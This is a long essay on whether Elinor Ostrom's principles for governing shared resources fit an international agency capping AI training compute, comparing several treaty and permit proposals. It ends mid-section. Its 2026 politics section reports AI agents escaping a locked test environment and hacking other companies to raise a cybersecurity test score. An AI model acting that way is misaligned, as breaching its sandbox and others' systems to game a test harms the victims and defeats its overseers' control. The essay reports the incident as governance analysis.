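# Ostrom's design principles for shared resources, applied to an international agency capping AI compute

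## Ostrom's eight principles and what a compute cap is

Ostrom's design principles are eight features common to communities that kept a shared pasture, fishery or irrigation system going for generations. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom published the list in 1990 and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how shared resources are governed. A compute cap is a ban on training any artificial intelligence (AI) system with more than an agreed amount of computing power, or compute. Several draft treaties would create an international agency to enforce one. The agency would have to decide who is subject to its rules, who checks compliance, what happens to violators and who can change the rules. Ostrom's principles address the same questions, but they come from villages and fishing ports, whereas a handful of firms and states hold most of the world's AI chips.

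### Hardin's herdsmen and Ostrom's reply

Ostrom was answering an argument that the ecologist Garrett Hardin had made famous. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) described a pasture open to all and a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal. The herdsman keeps everything the animal earns, which Hardin put at nearly +1, but the extra grazing harms everyone's herd, so he bears only a fraction of the −1 in damage. Suppose ten herdsmen use the pasture, and an extra animal earns one unit but does five units of damage. Its owner bears half a unit of the damage and so gains half a unit overall, while the group as a whole loses four. Every herdsman has the same incentive, so they keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

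Hardin saw pollution as this calculation in reverse, with people putting something harmful into the commons instead of taking something good out. Private property might save a pasture, but air and flowing water can't easily be fenced. To protect those, Hardin wanted laws and taxes, or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected".

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) restated the problem as a game between two herders. If each grazes half the number of animals the meadow can support, each earns 10 units. If both overgraze, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Overgrazing earns a herder more whatever the other does (11 against 10, or 0 against −1), so both overgraze and earn nothing.

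The usual remedy is an outside authority that fines overgrazers, say by 2 units. An authority that never errs solves the problem, because a herder whose neighbour shows restraint now gets 9 from overgrazing and 10 from restraint. Ostrom then considered an authority that catches overgrazers seven times in ten and wrongly fines restrained herders three times in ten. If the neighbour shows restraint, a herder now gets an average of 9.4 from restraint and 9.6 from overgrazing. Both herders overgraze again, and each loses an average of 1.4 units after fines, which is worse than having no authority. With these payoffs, the authority must judge correctly more than three times in four to do any good. A heavier fine would lower that threshold, so the exact figure matters less than the general result that an enforcer who cannot tell who is cheating can leave everyone poorer.

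Ostrom added a version, mostly ignored by policy writers, in which the herders work out their own contract, pay someone to enforce it, and are bound only if both agree. Either can refuse a bad bargain and be no worse off than before. Ostrom did not present this as the cure for every commons. She noted that the herders may misjudge how much grazing the meadow can support, or that their own monitoring may break down.

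Her larger objection was that Hardin had described a pasture with no members and no rules. Economists call that open access, but many real commons have both members and rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a regulation of 1517 barred any citizen from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Confusing the two has done damage. Governments in Nepal, Thailand, Niger and India nationalised forests that villages had managed, partly on the theory that villagers could not restrain themselves. Some of them then hired too few foresters to enforce the new regulations and paid them so badly that bribes became common. As Ostrom tells it, nationalisation created open access where there had been limited access before.

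### What makes a resource common-pool

A common-pool resource has two properties. Keeping people away from it is difficult, though not impossible, and what one user takes is no longer available to others. Economists call the second property subtractability. Fish in a bay have both properties, because patrolling the bay is expensive and a fish caught by one boat cannot be caught by another. A weather forecast is not subtractable, since any number of people can use it without using it up. A loaf of bread in a shop is subtractable, but it is not a common-pool resource because the shopkeeper can easily refuse to hand it over.

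When it is costly to exclude people, they can benefit from a well-kept canal without helping to clean it. Subtractability, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others, leads to overuse. Ostrom distinguished the resource system, such as a fishing ground, from the units people take from it, such as tonnes of fish. A renewable system lasts as long as its users, whom she called "appropriators", take out no more on average than nature replaces.

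Ostrom's examples of resource systems included bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers. A shared mainframe qualifies because its users compete for processor time. Supporters of a compute cap, however, worry about what the processors might be used to build, and hardly at all about the supply running out.

### How Ostrom found the principles

Ostrom drew the principles from other people's fieldwork. Anthropologists, historians, engineers and others had written case studies of individual fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, mostly without reading work from outside their own disciplines. Ostrom's colleagues at Indiana University quickly found nearly 1,000 such cases, and the bibliography later approached 5,000. The team selected a much smaller set that recorded the resource, its users, their rules and the results.

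Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful communities had in common, but their rules differed too much. Japanese villages gave harvesting rights to households, for example, while in eastern Spain a right to water went with a piece of land. In a later chapter in *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, eds., 2009), she recalled spending weeks on the cases and "thinking that I was a dope" for finding no pattern. She then looked for more general regularities among the lasting institutions. She did not assume that the farmers and fishers had these regularities in mind.

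In plain words, they are these:

1. Clearly defined boundaries. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Under a law of 1483, an outsider who bought land in Törbel gained no right to the shared pasture.

2. Rules that fit the place and match costs to benefits. Limits on use suit local conditions, and users contribute labour, materials or money in keeping with what they take. Alicante in Spain has had a dam since 1594 and auctions its water. Valencia's farmers, who had no large dam until 1951, take water in turn along the canal.

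3. Collective choice. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two Valencian canals met in a monastery to settle who had rights to water, how to share it in bad years and how to choose their officials.

4. Monitoring. Those who watch over the resource and its users either answer to the users or are users themselves. Where irrigators take turns, the next farmer in line is waiting nearby and will notice if the one before runs over time.

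5. Graduated sanctions. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence. In one Nepali village that Ostrom visited, an irrigator who ignored a verbal warning could expect to see a cow from the family's fields penned in the village centre until the household paid a modest fee.

6. Conflict resolution. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home. Valencia's water court meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral, hears cases without lawyers and decides at once.

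7. Recognition of the right to organise. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. Canadian officials fell short of this at Port Lameron in Nova Scotia, where fishers had long governed their own grounds: the officials froze licences for herring nets without notice and threatened to confiscate unlicensed nets.

8. Nested enterprises. Where a resource is part of a larger system, small organisations run local affairs inside bigger ones. In the Spanish region of Murcia, each canal community has its own officials, and these officials meet every year in an assembly for the whole irrigated plain.

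The wording of the principles has changed a little since 1990. A later restatement, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, renames the second principle "proportional equivalence between benefits and costs" and requires only that monitors be "at least partially accountable" to users. Other scholars wanted to split the first principle into one for the boundary around a resource and one for the boundary around its users, since one can be clear when the other isn't. For example, African herders may know exactly who has a claim to graze even though the land they graze shifts with the rain.

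### Why the principles might work, and how far the evidence goes

Ostrom's explanation starts from a farmer's promise to keep a burdensome rule as long as most of the others do. Nobody wants to hold back while the neighbours help themselves, so each farmer needs to know what the others are doing. Monitoring provides that knowledge, and a monitor who finds no cheating learns that it is safe to keep complying. A light first penalty shows an offender that others have noticed, without making a normally reliable neighbour resentful. People who help make the rules can also write ones that are easy to check.

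No outside authority handled day-to-day enforcement in the long-lasting cases, and Ostrom thought this was what needed explaining. *Ostrom Design Principles*, a summary from the Ostrom Workshop, a research centre at Indiana University, likewise describes successful institutions as ones that the users of the resource developed.

Ostrom drew the principles from the lasting cases, so those cases were almost bound to fit them. The failures are a better test. She compared the successes with fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka, an irrigation project in Sri Lanka and groundwater basins in California, and none of the clear failures met more than three of the eight principles. Three of the Californian basins appear on both sides of the comparison. Before their users reformed them, they met two principles and were heading for ruin, because people were pumping out more water than the rain replaced. Afterwards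 they met all eight and held up for decades. This change within the same basins is more persuasive than a contrast between a Swiss village and a Turkish bay, which differ in many other ways. The sample is still small, and Ostrom chose the cases because they showed the process clearly and did not claim they were typical.

In 1990 Ostrom wrote that she was "not yet willing to argue" that the principles were necessary conditions for a lasting institution. In the chapter for Ingram and Hong, written after other researchers had tested the list on further cases, she still thought it unlikely that any such list could be both necessary and sufficient. She expected a group that met most of the principles to be more likely to survive a shock, and a group that met none to fail fairly soon. She also warned planners against building one-size-fits-all projects from the list, and suggested turning each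 principle into a question about a particular place, such as who is monitoring and what reason they have to do it well.

The limits that Ostrom set on her cases matter even more for a compute cap. Each resource was renewable, scarce and within a single country, and between 50 and 15,000 people depended on it heavily for their living. She excluded situations in which users could do major harm to outsiders, including all pollution problems where one side pollutes what another needs. She also excluded groups able to form a cartel and move the market price. A few companies training powerful AI systems may well fall under both exclusions. The principles could still be useful for such companies, but any case for applying them has to rest on more than the original evidence.

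### FLOP, chips and training runs

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers called parameters. To train a network, a computer feeds it text or other data, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step on numbers stored in a format computers use for fractions and very large values.

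For language models there is a handy rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The factor of 6 comes from the roughly two operations each parameter takes part in when the network processes a token, plus about four more when the computer works out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A developer can make this estimate before training starts.

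An ordinary processor would take far too long to do a calculation of that size. AI chips, also called accelerators, carry out many thousands of these operations at once and have fast memory to supply the data. NVIDIA's H100, launched in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of that, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP would take one H100 almost 800 years, or ten thousand of them about a month.

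Memory requirements also force developers to use many chips. Training a model of 100 billion parameters by the usual methods means keeping about 1.6 terabytes of working data in memory, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the data alone fills twenty chips. The chips must also exchange results constantly over very fast links, which is why developers normally put them in one building or in a few closely connected ones. Ten thousand H100s draw about seven megawatts, not counting cooling. A large training run is therefore a fairly conspicuous industrial operation, and proposals to limit AI through compute depend heavily on this.

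Chips differ in speed, so a plain count of them is a poor measure of computing capacity. The H100-equivalent expresses a stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same capacity. NVIDIA's older A100 is roughly a third as fast at the arithmetic used in AI, so it counts as about a third of a unit. The conversion is rough, since it depends on the numerical precision and usually ignores memory and networking. The amount of computation done with the chips is measured separately, in FLOP. An inspector can count the chips in a hall, but needs other evidence to learn how many operations went into a particular model.

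### What a cap forbids and what it allows

If a treaty sets the cap at 10²⁵ FLOP, no developer may carry out a training run larger than that. Smaller runs stay legal, and so does using a finished system, even if its total computation across all users far exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Weather forecasters can keep their supercomputers. A treaty may also limit chip ownership or require owners to register their chips, but those are separate rules that help an agency enforce the cap.

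The cap applies to each training run, so a company could train fifty models just below the limit without breaking it, and one company's run doesn't reduce what another may use. Fishing quotas, by contrast, divide up a total catch, so a larger share for one boat leaves less for the others.

A workable cap has to count all the operations that went into a model, including those used to train any earlier model it builds on. Otherwise, a developer could train a model up to the limit, stop, and begin a "new" run from the saved parameters. The cap also uses FLOP as a stand-in for what people fear, which is what the trained system will be able to do. Nobody can measure that before the system exists, but the number of operations can be estimated in advance. The stand-in becomes less accurate with algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same ability with less compute.

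The purpose of a compute cap is also unlike anything in Ostrom's cases. Her irrigators and herders were fairly small groups who shared out water and grass so that there would be more next year, and who expected their grandchildren to use the same resources. A compute cap is meant to stop something from happening at all. During the depression of the 1930s, almost every household in one Japanese village grew desperate enough to break the rules of the common forest, sneaking in at night to cut forbidden trees. Witnesses kept quiet because they believed that the trouble would pass and the forest could stand the damage, and the forest survived. Supporters of a compute cap do not think the world could count on the same luck with even one run above the cap.

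## What the proposed agency would do

As of December 2026, no international agency limits how much compute anyone may use to train AI. Researchers have proposed several such agencies, with different purposes. The strictest would stop AI from becoming more capable until someone knows how to control it, while the loosest would oversee a market in which developers buy and sell the right to train large systems.

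### A treaty that leaves the agency for later

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty with two compute thresholds. Governments that signed would prohibit anyone, including their own armed forces, from developing, possessing or using a system above the Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers working between that limit and the Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules, which might include outside audits and a forecast of what the system could do. A separate clause would ban AI at or above human level, regardless of how much compute it uses.

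Signatories would report where their large stocks of advanced chips are, rehearse emergency plans for stopping a training run as it crosses the threshold, and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the numbers. They would only promise to negotiate in good faith over creating the agency, which would verify compliance, adjust the thresholds and do its own research on controlling powerful AI. If the agency found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely, it could lift the moratorium.

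Miotti also postponed the rules for how independent evaluators could investigate inside a country. Until governments agreed on those rules, each would police its own companies, and other governments would have to rely on its reports and their own spies. Ostrom's farmers followed burdensome rules partly because they could see whether their neighbours did, whereas governments under this treaty would see much less of each other's compliance.

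### A technical body under two governments

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) filled in much of what Miotti had left open. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. They want to ensure that, for decades if necessary, nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. They concede that governments are not yet willing to sign the agreement.

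The MIRI draft would create an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council would set policy and the budget by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Its divisions would track chips, check what the chips are doing, decide which research to restrict and gather intelligence from governments. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. Other countries could join the agreement without getting a seat on the Council.

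Training above a Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Developers would need permission for training between a Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP and the Strict Threshold, and could train without oversight below 10²² FLOP. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Any training of a model older than the agreement would count as post-training.

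The separate limit exists because of those older models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. No treaty could take those back, but it could still stop anyone from improving them much. People could go on using them, whereas Miotti's ban on possession and use would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released months before Miotti wrote. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of the agreement, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

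The Strict Threshold is lower than the amount of training compute leading developers were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model not far behind the best of that year, used about three times the threshold. Scher and colleagues set it low to leave room for algorithmic progress and because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous.

Both drafts set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but they count operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. Taken literally, that definition excludes most modern training. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the total by switching formats.

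These limits would be hard to enforce unless somebody knew where the chips were. The MIRI draft therefore covers every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, governments would have to find all such clusters on their territory and bring them into facilities declared to the Technical Body. Governments would also have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger centre and use them remotely.

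The registration threshold of 16 H100s is a compromise. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. A higher threshold would therefore be easier to enforce, but it would also allow more computing on unregistered clusters. By their estimate, 16 H100s running efficiently would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, 10²³ FLOP would take roughly ten weeks, so a patient developer could carry out a run that legally needs permission on a cluster too small to require registration.

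The Technical Body would also track new AI chips from the factory onwards, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making them. The Body would normally refuse to allow chip sales to countries outside the agreement, which gives those countries a reason to join. The draft restricts research into more efficient training, to slow algorithmic progress, and also restricts work on faster AI chips.

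### Getting permission for a run of 10²³ FLOP

Suppose a company in Seoul wants to train a new language model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. A rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the run would need 6 × 7 billion × 2.4 trillion, or about 10²³ FLOP. A hundred H100s could do that in about a month. Under the MIRI draft, the run would be supervised but not banned, because it is ten times the size at which supervision starts and a tenth of the size at which the ban starts.

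If South Korea had joined the agreement, its government would have to report the run to the Technical Body before training began. The report would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The Technical Body's staff could examine the data at the company's site or through a secure system, under supervision and with their access logged. If they couldn't see enough, the Technical Body could refuse the run for that reason alone. It would also approve in advance a set of small changes that the engineers could make during the run.

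Inspectors from the United States and China must then be at the facility in person. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, which the Technical Body maintains, and they may not take data or storage devices away. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing before it starts, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The article for this procedure sets no deadline for their decision. The company in Seoul would need approval from two foreign countries, both home to its competitors.

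Once training begins, the Technical Body may monitor it and ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause to that run, or to a whole class of similar runs, until it considers them safe to continue. After training, it can ask for the finished model and test it, partly to learn whether the thresholds still make sense. Other governments get no access to the model unless its owner agrees.

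The company might instead want to use its 10²³ FLOP to improve a model from before the agreement. It would still need permission, and 10²³ FLOP is the most the post-training limit allows. The Technical Body can also make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and these can allow runs even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Two looser designs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants the largest training runs to go ahead, but safely. Belfield would model an International AI Agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and promotes nuclear energy. The AI agency would write common safety standards, check that companies and countries follow them, and help spread the benefits of AI. National regulators would do much of this work. A company planning a run above about 10²⁶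 FLOP, a hundred times the Strict Threshold, would notify its own government and submit a risk assessment. In time it might also need approval. Belfield expects the 10²⁶ figure to rise over the years so that it still covers only the few largest runs.

Countries would take part to get chips. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that did not comply with the agency's standards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly restricts exports of nuclear material. Only a small group would have to cooperate, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long.

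Belfield would build this up slowly, perhaps over decades. It would begin with a unique identifier for each chip and a register that could run on reports from six companies. Audits would follow, then security features on the chips. Members would withhold chips from outsiders only at the end.

Belfield thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China, because the scheme grows out of export controls that the United States designed largely to hold China back. But without China, the agency could not reassure the American and Chinese governments about each other's training runs, and that reassurance is a central purpose of the MIRI draft. Belfield also accepted that withholding chips encourages smuggling and pushes countries to develop their own, and that critics may call the arrangement unfair, as they do the nuclear treaty.

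In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, the economist Christoph proposes rationing large-scale training with tradable permits, an idea taken from the European Union's carbon market. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them over a given period. Developers would need permits for the compute they use, and those with better safeguards would need fewer. Christoph gives no figures, but suppose a company plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If independent evaluators judge its safeguards good and assign a multiplier of 0.5, it needs permits for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a multiplier of 2, it needs permits for 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Random audits and escalating penalties would deter cheating, and the money from permit auctions could pay for auditors in poorer countries. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a similar market to make AI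 more efficient and more widely accessible.

A cap on total compute would make it more like fish in a bay, because no one else could use a permit that one company had used. Ostrom's work on sharing a limited supply therefore fits tradable permits better than a ban. Supporters of a ban would still object, because a rich company could buy enough permits for the largest training run in history. The risk weighting could also allow actual training to exceed the cap. If every company earned a multiplier of 0.5, permits for 10²⁷ FLOP would cover 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training.

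Christoph acknowledges that regulators would struggle to define high-stakes runs and that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold. Europe's carbon market also started badly, with too many permits and a price crash. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 per cent. They had time to correct the mistake because carbon dioxide does its damage gradually. Whether an AI regulator would have time to correct its mistakes depends on how much harm a single run can do.

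The run of 10²³ FLOP would meet very different treatment under the four designs:

| Design | Main limit | What happens to a new run of 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | No system above 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer shows that it follows national safety rules |
| The MIRI draft | No run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and permission needed above 10²² | American and Chinese inspectors decide |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Extra scrutiny above about 10²⁶ FLOP | It goes ahead without prior notice |
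| Christoph's permits | Total compute for high-stakes runs | It needs permits only if the regulator calls it high-stakes |

### The politics in late 2026

Governments have adopted none of these designs, but people who build AI have begun to ask for a way to slow down. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment. The agents had then hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training.

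A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day.

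In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wanted the effort to be international because competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, which puts each in much the same position as Hardin's herdsman.

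In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all the leading laboratories to agree among themselves, immediately, on a framework for pacing AI development (New York State Assembly, 2026). Of these proposals, it is the closest to the contract between Ostrom's herders. Chinese companies would have to join for it to last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

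In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued the same month that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. David Sacks, President Trump's former "AI czar" and still an adviser, was unimpressed. He told the companies to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He opposed a system of government approvals and wanted AI companies to be disciplined by product liability, which lets injured people sue a manufacturer.

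In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks called the fears about AI "a panic". Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested someone had orchestrated the resignation of an Anthropic researcher that prompted the new calls for reform. The preference for liability is the more substantial point. Courts can adapt to harms that no regulator foresaw, and companies that expect to pay for damage have a reason to prevent it. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and supporters of a compute cap fear damage that courts could not repair.

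*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, set out principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes these evaluators as having access like that of employees. Under Amodei's principles, the government could also block risky training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

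Amodei opposes a general pause. The power to block training resembles the approval step in the MIRI draft, but it would come from Congress instead of a treaty and would be meant to slow progress, not halt it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the essay also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called them "regulatory capture", which means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Ostrom considered it a strength when the people who live under the rules help write them, but Sacks sees a danger in this when those people run the biggest AI companies.

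Any treaty would need both the United States and China, and the two have started to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The Chinese account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control".

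MIRI describes a possible path to its agreement that starts similarly. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Later, they would limit training and jointly test ways to check those limits. In their talks so far, the two countries have set up a channel and expressed a general wish for guardrails, but they have not announced any limit on training.

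## The case that the principles carry over to global problems

Governments that agreed to cap AI training would have no world government to enforce the agreement. Similarly, no outside authority policed Ostrom's irrigators and herders day to day. Some researchers think this similarity matters more than the difference in size. They argue that a treaty between states and a contract between herders solve the same kind of problem, so what makes one last should help the other last too.

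### The same problem at two sizes

Soon after Ostrom published the principles, *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* (McGinnis and Ostrom, 1992) gave three reasons for applying research on small commons to international cooperation. First, many local and global problems are alike in substance. For example, fleets from a dozen countries can overfish an ocean much as a dozen boats can overfish a bay. Second, users face the same underlying logic at both scales, so the principles of successful cooperation should be similar. Third, a global regime that undermines local cooperation is unlikely to last.

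For a compute cap, the argument about logic matters most, because there is no local version of the problem to learn from. Ostrom's two-herder game stays the same if the players are two governments and cheating means training AI above the cap, as long as both governments, like the herders, rank cheating alone first and prefer restraint by both to cheating by both.

The principles might not carry over to a compute cap, because governments may disagree about whether the damage would happen at all, whereas herders who share a pasture can look at the grass together. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill its own citizens has nothing to gain from training it alone, so it needs only good evidence that others are holding back. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary prefers an open race to a cap, and better monitoring will not change that preference.

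Hardin's model assumed that everyone is selfish. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom, Burger and colleagues described a mixed population. Some users never cooperate, some cooperate only when they are sure that nobody will exploit them, some cooperate first and hope that others will reciprocate, and a few may be genuine altruists. Cooperation can take hold and grow if the purely selfish are not too numerous at the start, and if people can recognise one another and build reputations. These conditions used to favour small groups, but Ostrom and colleagues thought that tracking devices, the internet and the news media now let members of large groups monitor each other.

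The few governments and companies able to train the largest AI systems know each other well, so concern for their reputations could encourage them to comply. But a fishery can survive a few people who never cooperate, while even one developer who ignored a compute cap could cause a disaster if the cap's supporters are right about the danger of a single training run.

Ostrom and colleagues also compared self-governing groups with the official schemes meant to improve on them. In Nepal, researchers had data on 97 irrigation systems owned by farmers and 21 owned by the government. On a scale where 200 per cent means all the land is in full use for two seasons, fields at the far end of the farmers' canals averaged 237 per cent, against 182 per cent on the government's. The farmers got these results with dams of mud, stone and trees, while the government used concrete and steel. At Chiregad, one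 government system replaced five that farmers had run, and it never supplied water reliably to more than two of the villages they had served. Its designers concentrated on engineering and did not study the rules the farmers used.

Pastures in northern Asia showed a similar pattern. About three-quarters of the grazing land had deteriorated in the Russian part of one region, and more than a third in the Chinese part. In Mongolia, where herders still moved between seasonal pastures under traditional group ownership, a tenth had deteriorated. These comparisons make a good case against assuming that a central authority will manage a resource better than its users. They also suggest that an AI agency could install excellent chip-tracking equipment and still fail if the countries had no working rules between them, but they can't show that governments will cooperate as well as Nepali farmers do.

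Ostrom and colleagues expected the move to a global scale to be hard for six reasons. There are far more people to organise, and they have less culture in common. Global resources affect one another, as forests and the climate do. Conditions change faster, which makes past experience a poorer guide. Governments are bound only by treaties they accept, so some can hold out for special privileges before joining. Finally, there is only one planet, whereas people who ruined a local resource could once move elsewhere.

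The first difficulty is much smaller for a compute cap, because very few organisations can train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas Ostrom and colleagues were thinking of six billion people using the atmosphere. The need for consent is still a difficulty. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could hold out for better terms.

### Ozone, lobsters and cod

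Four years later, Ostrom returned to large commons in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003). The paper identifies five conditions that make a commons easier to govern, though few places meet all of them. The conditions are that people can monitor the resource cheaply and understand the results, circumstances change at a moderate pace, users often meet face to face, users can keep outsiders away at low cost, and users support enforcement themselves.

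Compute is fairly easy to monitor, at least in large data centres, and outsiders are fairly easy to exclude because a small group of countries dominates the supply of advanced chips. The pace of change makes compute harder to govern. Dietz and colleagues compared governing a commons to a race in which rules become less effective as technology improves and people find ways round them. Algorithmic progress would weaken a compute cap in the same way. Support for enforcement is also weak, since no government has yet accepted a limit.

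The best global example in the article is the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Before governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, the concentration of the three main ozone-destroying chemicals was rising faster than that of carbon dioxide. The rise slowed by the early 1990s, and by 2003 the concentration seemed to have stabilised, while carbon dioxide kept climbing. This case matters for applying Ostrom's work to AI because it involves pollution that harms outsiders, which she left out of her original study.

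The ozone treaty shows that governments can protect a global commons. It is weaker evidence for the eight principles, since Dietz and colleagues did not check which of them the treaty met. Other things also helped the treaty succeed. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned substances, so people could still have refrigerators. A company that wants to build the world's most capable AI system has no obvious substitute for building it.

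Two fisheries in the US state of Maine come closer to testing the principles. Lobster fishers strongly influenced the state's rules through their own formal and informal institutions, and nearly everyone complied. The rules for cod and similar fish came from above and relied on models that fishers did not believe. Compliance was fairly low, and those stocks declined. Lobster catches rose sharply after 1986. Dietz and colleagues did not credit the rules with the increase, but they thought the rules had probably prevented a collapse.

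The northern cod stock in eastern Canada collapsed. The government took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977. During the 1980s it believed the stock was recovering, so it allowed generous catches, licensed more fishers and subsidised new boats. Its scientists treated several distinct populations as one and relied on catch data from offshore vessels. Fishers nearer the coast were landing smaller and smaller fish and doubted the official estimates, but the government ignored them. An international AI agency could make a similar mistake if it counted chips and FLOP but ignored engineers who saw that smaller training runs were producing surprisingly capable systems.

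Dietz and colleagues considered Ostrom's principles well established for local resources but "less well tested" at larger scales. They picked out three strategies as especially relevant to large problems. Scientists, users and the public should discuss the evidence in a structured way. Institutions should exist at several levels, even if their work overlaps. Governance should also combine different types of institution, such as markets, government regulation and community rules, because several types are harder to evade than one.

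They also looked at why some markets in pollution permits worked better than others. American schemes for sulphur dioxide and for lead did well, while trading in production quotas for ozone-destroying chemicals was less successful. The schemes differed in, among other things, how predictable the quantities were, how many producers they covered, how much those producers varied and how clearly they defined the permits. Christoph's permits for AI training would cover few producers, which should help, but algorithmic progress makes it hard to predict what an owner will be able to build with the compute a permit allows.

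### Stern's extension to risky technologies

Paul Stern, one of the three, had been studying large commons since the 1970s. He had built a laboratory game in which people chose between driving to work alone and sharing a car while oil ran out. He doubted that the results would hold outside the laboratory, where people who share a resource usually can't meet. In *Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011), he examined whether each of Ostrom's eight principles applied to global resources and to the risks of emerging technologies.

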